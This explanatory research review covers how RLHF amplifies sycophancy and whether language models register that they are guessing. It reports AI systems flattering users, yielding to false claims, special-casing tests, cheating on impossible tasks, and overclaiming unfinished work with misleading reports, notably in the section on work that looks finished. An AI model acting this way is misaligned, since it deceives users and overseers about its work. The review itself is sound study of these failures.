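People can't rate every answer that a model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers instead collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and they train a second model to predict the picks. This reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score, r(x, y). Developers often fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

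$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters split evenly between two answers, the scores should be equal. If 55 percent choose the first, its score should be higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

Now suppose that a user has said something false, and that 55 percent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake. Agreement is then worth 0.2 points. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a bias. The standard method looks for a high reward without straying too far from the model it started with. Its ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the total to 1, where β measures how hard the training pushes.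 If the model started out agreeing with a share p of such statements, its new share q satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{0.2\beta}$$

A model that agreed 20 percent of the time at the start will agree 23 percent of the time at β = 1, 65 percent at β = 10 and 93 percent at β = 20. Strong optimisation makes the model agree almost every time, even though the raters only slightly preferred agreement.

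The bias doesn't always grow. If a model never agrees with the false statement, training has nothing to amplify. The bias can also shrink if raters care much more about some corrections than others. For example, if agreement wins 55 percent of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten but only 1 percent in the tenth, it scores 0.28 lower than correction on average, and gentle training makes the model agree less. Under strong optimisation the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few agreeable answers with exceptional scores could make the model agree more instead.

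Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. For each factual question on which the user held a wrong view, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had an assistant write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses to choose from increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher on average and fell on the others. The same reward can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

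Subtracting 0.2 points from every answer that agrees with a false statement would exactly cancel the bias in the example. But this requires a detector to identify both whether an answer endorses a claim and whether the claim is false, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### How biased are the raters?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked in real preference data for evidence that raters cause sycophancy, which until then had been only a hypothesis. They first showed that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were all sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when the user objected. They then had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data in terms of 23 features, and checked which features predicted the rater's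 choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the correction came without any explanation, while the sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but it scored lower 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

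Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. But such repetition fell when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

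In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the bias in three datasets, including the Anthropic data (HH-RLHF). Because agreement isn't sycophantic if the user is right, they had an AI grader judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap on invalid moral claims |
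|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. This counts against the simple claim that raters just love flattery, but a weak preference is enough for the amplification argument. Excluding ties, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time, more than the 55 percent in the example above. And a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are correct may just learn to agree, much as the CoinRun agents learned to move right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar worry.

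On Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes the bias worse, because a person who holds a false belief will prefer the answer that repeats it. The last column fits the conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways. Raters may also share a bias because they share working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that checking whether raters agree won't remove such a bias.

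AI judges don't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges' instructions played those values down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it.

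### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

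OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The people pressing those buttons were judging replies to their own messages, as on Chatbot Arena. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. Users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers at OpenAI thought it felt slightly off, but the company sided with the users. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI called this account an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. Still, developers rarely name a particular reward as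 a likely cause of a product fault.

### When does a model start to give in?

If raters' approval is the cause of sycophancy, a model should not be sycophantic before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training). The checkpoints belong to five lineages of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3 (which starts from the Llama base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The developers of OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 had also published checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model.

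The models answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets. A claim such as "I think the answer is B" came either before the question or in reply to the model's answer. Another reply objected without suggesting an answer: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

Yao and colleagues argue that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, mixes up how far a claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. They measure firmness by the model's lead:

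$$\text{lead}=\ln\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{named answer})}$$

The push is how much the claim reduces this lead, and the model can switch to the named answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the named wrong answer 0.2 has a lead of 1.1, so a push of 1.5 changes its answer. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01, the lead is 4.6 and the same push does not change the answer. Post-training made the leads two to twenty times larger without a matching gain in accuracy, so a released model can look more robust than its base model just because it is more confident.

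Sycophancy has two forms with different origins. In one, models shift their answers toward a claim placed before the question. Every base model did this, and a professor's claim moved it further than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each lineage and dataset, and the base and released models agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 cases, so this form comes from pretraining. Some of the shift has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it moved models between half as far and just as far as the professor's claim did.

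Faced with a bare objection, the three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their correct answers. OLMo-2's base model could not be measured because it stopped answering with a letter. The three models gave up almost none of their firmest answers and at most 20 percent at other levels of firmness, except that Qwen2.5's base model gave up more of the answers it held loosely. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up more answers than its base model at every level of firmness. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest ones.

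But the habit of giving in when a user objects was already there after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In Tülu-3, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave in the most and DPO reduced the rate, while in OLMo-2 the rate rose at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning uses no ratings, but perhaps its example dialogues contain many assistants who apologise when a user objects and few who keep their answer. Approval could also influence the examples indirectly, since developers take some of them from existing assistants, which may have been through preference training themselves. Yao and colleagues can't say which ingredient of the training is responsible.

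Naming an alternative made matters worse. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had got right, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question. Base models switched too. Llama's did so about half the time, however firm its answer had been. In all these results, the models gave only a single answer letter after at most two turns, and a model that reasons before it answers might behave differently.

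### A second search for the origin

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) seems to contradict this conclusion. It examined 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from the middle of pretraining, and found that in most lineages the models already yielded to users before post-training.

In one of Huang and Cai's 240 moral scenarios, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. They write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then states the opposite opinion, questions the verdict or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Huang and Cai measure how much more often the model abandons the first verdict after disagreement or questioning than after a neutral remark.

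For OLMo 3 7B, the difference under an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after its developers introduced data containing instructions. For Apertus, a Swiss open model, the difference stayed low throughout pretraining, then rose from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon, another open model, yielded to opposing opinions from its first available checkpoint.

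Much of the disagreement may come from whose answer the model had to defend. Yao and colleagues looked at correct answers that the model had chosen itself, while Huang and Cai's models had to defend a verdict written by someone else, which they may never have favoured. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 dropped that verdict 46 percent of the time even after the neutral remark. The opposing opinion also names the alternative, and naming it was enough to sway Llama's base model in the other experiment.

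The word "base" is also misleading, because the OLMo 3 base model had already been trained on instructions and worked answers. Both sets of results would make sense if models learn to give in from example dialogues, at whichever stage those first appear in training. This explanation fits K2-Horizon less well, and neither study isolated the cause.

In Huang and Cai's results, preference training clearly affects which questions a model yields on, more than how often it yields. The amount of yielding typically changed by only 11 points, up or down, from base model to release. Using Tülu-3 8B's checkpoint from after preference training to predict which questions the released model would yield on removed 85 percent of the error left after accounting for the released model's behaviour without pressure. Using another model built from the same Llama base removed 19 percent. On the peanut story, an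 opposing opinion raised one Llama-based model's chance of switching from 12 to 94 percent, and another's from 49 to 60.

The reward can strengthen or weaken a model's existing tendency toward sycophancy, but these experiments don't support the idea that raters create it from nothing. In the GPT-4o update, a reward that had been weakening this tendency may have lost its influence.

### Is some of it reasonable?

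When a user says "I think the answer is B", that is evidence, and a model should not always ignore it. Suppose users who volunteer an answer to a four-option question are right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options. If the model initially gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.05, Bayes' rule still favours A by 4 to 1 after the user says B. If it initially gives A 0.6 and B 0.3, the user's answer puts B ahead by more than 2 to 1, and the model should switch.

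Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy occurs when this useful process gives too much weight to the user. They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on questions the models could answer correctly, adding a false claim and varying its source. The models followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than the user. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly sided with the source.

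In another test, the prompt told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. This is good evidence against the model working out what would please this particular user. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the tendency came from training for approval, because a habit learned from raters could persist when no rater is watching, just as Langosco's agents kept collecting useless keys.

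In each of two small open models, Shapira and colleagues also found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed close to normal, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched instead for the weights that supported that willingness, roughly a third of the 1,000 were the same.

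Updating explains a good deal, and the Bayesian example also gives a way to test whether the updating is reasonable. A model that updates reasonably should keep its firm answers much more often than its loose ones when a user casually objects. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5's released model roughly followed this pattern, changing nearly all its loosest answers and about a quarter of its firmest when the user named an alternative. The OLMo-2 checkpoints changed every one of their firmest answers, which a stranger's opinion could not justify.

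Stated expertise provides another test, since a reasonable listener would trust an expert more. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions and found that accuracy varied by at most 2 percentage points whether the user claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in something else or no expert at all. The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered accuracy by 29 points when X was wrong. That drop is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because X is the literal answer to the question.

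The updating view also changes how to read the scores of newer models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion on 21 percent of questions and Sonnet 5 on 78 percent, but the lower rate isn't necessarily better, because on half of these questions the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 seems to resist suggestions in general more than it distinguishes good ones from bad.

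Flattery also persists, especially where nobody can check the answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's praise exceeded what the user's contribution deserved, given the user's expected ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 0.3 percent of its replies on chemistry questions and 41.9 percent on moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9 percent. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels, but the difference between subjects is very large.

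### Work that looks finished

Flattery doesn't work on software tests, but tests check only the cases their author thought of. Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests try 1900, 2000 and 2024. A function that stores the right answers for those three years and returns "no" for all others will pass. Programmers call this special-casing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it when it returned the values the tests expected. A user who is then told that all the tests pass has been told the truth, but the program is useless because it gets every other leap year wrong.

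For research or large software projects, a grader often has to judge the work partly from the model's own description of it. Suppose an honest report of half-finished work earns 0.4 points, while a claim that the work is finished earns 1 point if the grader believes it and nothing otherwise. If graders believe 70 percent of such false claims, overclaiming earns 0.7 points on average. Guessing a birthday on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers is worthwhile by the same calculation.

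In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes behaviour that fits this incentive. He found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to async, a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but didn't make the program use them. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model said it had deliberately kept the old code for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

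Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor incentives in reinforcement learning, which come from how developers grade work that is hard to check. He guesses that training rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. He describes a jumble of learned habits that together resemble trying to appear successful, and he doesn't think the models have a coherent plan to deceive. Such a jumble is close to what this reference means by a drive.

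His evidence is one expert's experience, with few counts and no access to the training. He also gives models unusually hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time, and he expects the problem to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person watching. Some of it could be inability, or a habit of finishing before the model runs out of room for text, since Opus 4.5 often stopped just short of that limit. But inability alone is hard to square with how quickly the model admitted the problem when he asked it directly. AI reviewers often accepted the inflated reports too, which is worrying if similar AIs grade models during training.

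Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, still cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's published reports that it was somewhat, but not hugely, better behaved overall. He gave a 70 percent chance that the problems he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for these models. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

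## Does the model register that it is guessing?

When Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had really converted his program, it answered that it hadn't, so it could probably have given the right answer when it wrote the misleading report. An invented birthday is harder to judge. If some part of the model's calculation marks the person as unknown and the model gives a date anyway, it has a tendency to answer whether or not it has learned the answer, and developers could try to connect that mark to an "I don't know". If nothing in the calculation distinguishes the invented date from a learned one, the false answer is simply an error, and the model has no basis for determining when to admit ignorance, even if training rewards it for doing so.

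An answer such as "15-06" looks the same whether or not the model registers that it is guessing. Researchers therefore train models to predict whether they will answer correctly, or examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and counted how many were right. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the ideal prediction was two thirds. They call this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".

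The usual score for such predictions is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model knows gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen one it doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. These are the largest model's scores on new questions.

| Test questions | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
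| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but barely to stories. P(IK) also responded to evidence that the model had not been trained to use. The model estimated an 18 percent chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78 percent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

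A model could score well here just by learning which questions are hard for every model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different text. Model A alone could answer 650 of the test questions, and model B alone could answer another 826. A gave an average P(IK) of 0.46 to the questions only it could answer and 0.41 to those only B could answer. B gave 0.48 to its own set and 0.41 to A's. The predictions contain some information about the particular model, but a gap of 0.05 to 0.07 is small, and much of the rest may reflect how hard the questions are in general.

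Another limit is that the researchers adjusted the whole model while teaching it to make these predictions. They showed that a model can learn to tell what it knows, which is good news for training, but an ordinary model that hasn't been taught to do this may never use the information.

### What a probe can show

A probe leaves the model as it is. Each layer of the network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record this list, h, for many questions, note whether the model answered each one correctly, and fit a simple classifier:

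$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. If the classifier predicts errors on questions it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain information about those errors.

But the model may not use that information. A mechanic can hear from an engine's noise that a cylinder is misfiring, although the engine does nothing with the noise. To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. One method, steering, adds a multiple α of some direction d:

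$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha d$$

Suppose, as a simplification, that the model declines to answer when u · h is large, where u is a list of the model's own weights. Steering along the probe's direction w changes u · h by α(u · w). This change is zero if w and u are at right angles, so steering can then raise the probe's reading by any amount without causing a refusal.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into separate features and ranked them twice, by their weight in a probe and by their effect on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing the features that ranked high on both flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of random features or features that ranked high only by probe weight.

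### A switch for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals of ignorance that change behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They asked models from Gemma 2, Google's family of small open models, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

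One feature fired almost only on known names, such as Michael Jordan and the film "12 Angry Men", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" features also fired more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers then asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. It normally refused to answer some of them. When they turned up the "unknown" feature, it refused nearly all, and when they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce that feature, refusals fell sharply. The model had also declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented facts about him when they turned up the "known" feature.

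The features came from the base model, but they controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training had apparently connected refusal to a signal that was already there. The intervention was strong, though, at about twice the size of the activations it was added to, and the effects were weaker in Gemma's 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to complete the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as an assistant, it replied that it could find no such sports figure. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that any question in the chat format seems to switch on, so the model declines by default. For a name like Michael Jordan,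 "known answer" features switch the refusal off and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who is well known in AI, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active with Karpathy's name, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

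On this account, Karpathy's familiar name switched off the warning, so Haiku had no warning to override. The model did have a signal about its own knowledge, but that signal tracked whether his name was familiar, and the question was about one of his papers.

The evidence covers only a handful of prompts, and some of it does not fit the proposed mechanism, since turning on the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse to say what Michael Jordan plays. The researchers also needed interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

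Ferrando and colleagues also looked for cases of answering despite a warning by excluding refusals and studying only the questions the model answered. They searched the activations just before each answer for a feature that separated right answers from wrong ones. The best one in Gemma's 2-billion-parameter chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports saying that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so it seems to represent something like "not known". This is fairly direct evidence that the model sometimes answers despite a sign of ignorance. But when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the sign was stronger for the right answer about 27% of the time, so many of the false answers came with little or no warning.

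### Neurons that favour going along

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons, the smallest computing units of the network, that predict hallucination. They asked models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever saying "I don't know". They measured how much each neuron contributed as the model wrote the key words of its answer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty for using many neurons. The classifier used at most about one neuron in 3,000, and in some models one in 100,000.

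The table compares these "H-neurons" with equally many random neurons. The figures are the percentages of responses that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Model | Trivia, H-neurons | Trivia, random | Invented things, H-neurons | Invented things, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
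| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

The questions about invented things included one about who makes "volor pri octacap", a medicine that doesn't exist. The neurons found through trivia worked very well on these questions for most models but failed for Llama 3.1 8B. Since such questions have no true answer, the classifier may partly be doing the easier task of distinguishing answers from refusals. That might be why even random neurons reached 81 percent in Mistral 7B.

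Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Raising the activity generally made models more likely to answer questions with false premises (such as one about cats' feathers), accept false claims in the prompt, abandon a right answer when a user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. Lowering it generally had the opposite effect. The trend was not always steady, and Gemma 3 4B abandoned right answers more often and then less often as the factor rose. Gao and colleagues call these behaviors over-compliance, meaning that a model satisfies a request at the expense of truth or safety. They see guessing as one form of it.

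This is some of the best evidence that hallucination and sycophancy share a cause. But the compliance label is too broad. In the test with false claims in the prompt, a model scores as compliant if it answers in line with the text it was given, which is what a user wants when asking what a document says. In the *HalluLens* example of a document that places the Olympics on Mars, the compliant answer is correct.

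The neurons appear to date from pretraining. Classifiers built on the finished models also predicted false answers in the corresponding base models, with an AUROC above 0.86 on trivia for the Mistral family, and post-training had generally changed these neurons less than others. But the neurons can be older than some of the behaviour they influence. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, the tendency to back down when a user objects without giving a reason mostly appeared with later training. As with Gemma's refusals, post-training may have linked new behaviour to something already formed in pretraining.

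### Good detectors that fix nothing

Work from 2026 has mostly made detection look easier and control look harder. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a probe that perfectly separated real from invented names (AUROC 1.000) from the fifth layer onward. One component of the model also separated obscure real names from common ones at 0.993. Yet interventions meant to stop the model hallucinating failed. A single direction both detected and controlled the format of the output, but for hallucination the detecting and controlling directions were different, like w and u above.

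Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma refuse in general, even on questions about a famous basketball player, which may partly explain the apparent contradiction. A useful correction would make the model refuse only when it doesn't know the answer. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, and an ordinary probe reached 0.89. Steering with the single feature did not make the model's refusals match its ignorance any better.

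Two other papers report similar results with different material. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes detect hallucinations that steering does not correct. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a model's activations predicted mistakes early in its written reasoning, though the text itself showed no sign of them. Four kinds of intervention failed to improve the answers using this signal, and the paper calls the signal diagnostic rather than causal.

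A failed intervention is only limited evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. The experimenter may have intervened in the wrong place or too crudely, or the model may use the signal in combination with others. But these results do rule out the simple explanation that the model has a single, clear internal signal that it is guessing and doesn't act on it.

Sometimes a model's internal activity contains the right answer even though its output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials in which a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A probe on the last layer recovered the correct value 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance. It would be odd to call a wrong answer a guess in those cases, because the information was present and the calculation that produced the output failed to use it.

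When a model never learned a fact, its activations may show that it is guessing only after it has written the guess. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that activations carry information about whether an answer is true in two ways. When the model has the relevant knowledge, the information mostly comes from the link between the question and the answer. When it doesn't, the information tends to come from patterns in the answer the model has just written.

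The model may register uncertainty as competition among internal features, rather than as anything like a thought that it doesn't know the answer. *Ghost Tracks* reports preliminary evidence that one feature dominates when an answer is factual, whereas in a hallucination several compete and none clearly wins. We would expect such competition to produce inconsistent answers, like the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. The competition carries information about uncertainty, but the model needs some further step to turn that information into "I don't know".

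High detection scores can also mislead. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that many methods based on uncertainty are best at flagging responses that openly express uncertainty, which are not hallucinations. In one setting, these methods missed half of the confabulations, which are false answers worded without any doubt. Of the methods that measure uncertainty, those that read a model's internal state detected confabulations best.

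### Does a hallucinating model fail a lie detector?

The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that when researchers observe an AI in the middle of a hallucination, "the model activates features related to deception". If so, the model would register more than a lack of information.

Alexander names no study, but the most likely source is *Representation Engineering* (2023), which has a section on detecting lies and hallucinations. He had described its detector in an earlier essay, *The Road To Honest AI*. The paper reports a direction in a model's activations that tracks honesty. At each token, the detector adds up how far the activations point in the opposite direction across several layers. In one test, the model appeared honest when it said it had received a D-minus. But the detector also responded where the model was only considering what would happen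 if it lied, for instance at the words "say that I did better".

So the detector responds to the topic of lying as well as to actual lies. If it responds during a hallucination, the cause could be deception, uncertainty, or some other difference between invented statements and the ones used to build the detector. *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a reply to the earlier essay, argues that the paper doesn't show much advantage over ordinary probes. If so, the mechanic's problem applies here too.

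Features labelled "deception" are no more reliable. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) set up a game in which lying helped a model win, and models from every family they tested lied. Features with automatic labels about deception rarely fired during these lies, so if one fires during a hallucination, that is weak evidence that the model is being deceptive.

The best evidence on Alexander's side comes from a paper on another subject, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025). Researchers steered features related to deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B while it answered questions that test truthfulness. The model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. Features of this kind can evidently make a model say false things. But this doesn't show that they are active when a model invents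 a birthday without steering, because false answers can have other causes.

To lie, a speaker must also believe something other than what it says. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) says that most earlier work conflates lying with hallucination, and the two are hard to separate even for researchers who try. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, first asked models a question neutrally to record what they believed, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. When a second model reviewed the cases with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. The detectors were models retrained on these lies to answer "did you lie?", not probes. They reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned the surface form of each kind of lie.

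Human memory gives another reason for caution. People who have just heard the words "bed", "rest" and "dream" often sincerely remember hearing "sleep". Brain-imaging studies by Roberto Cabeza and colleagues in 2001 and by Scott Slotnick and Daniel Schacter in 2004 found that some brain responses differ between true and false memories even when people endorse both. A scanner could in principle pick out some false memories in people who are not lying or, as far as they can tell, even guessing. Similarly, a language model's internal activity could differ between true and false answers without giving the model any usable sign that something is wrong. Alexander stopped calling the model's false answers "lies" because the model is not holding back a better answer.

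### Which false answers come with a warning

The clearest cases of a model registering that it is guessing and answering anyway come from behaviour. GPT-5-mini was right far more often on the SimpleQA questions it chose to answer than on the extra ones it attempted when told to guess. Some internal signal must have separated the two groups, and the model must have been able to act on it, because it abstained on most of the second group until the instruction changed. Its wrong answers under that instruction were mostly guesses made despite this signal. Its predecessor, o4-mini, attempted nearly every question. It may have had the same signal without being trained to act on it, but its answers alone can't show whether it did.

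Models probably also register that they are guessing when asked about invented or very obscure names. Most of the models whose internals researchers have examined have a strong signal for unknown names. The signal exists before post-training, and in some chat models it triggers refusals. When a model with a strong signal makes up a manufacturer for volor pri octacap, it is therefore a poor explanation that the model could not detect an unknown name, although this may be the right explanation for Llama 3.1 8B.

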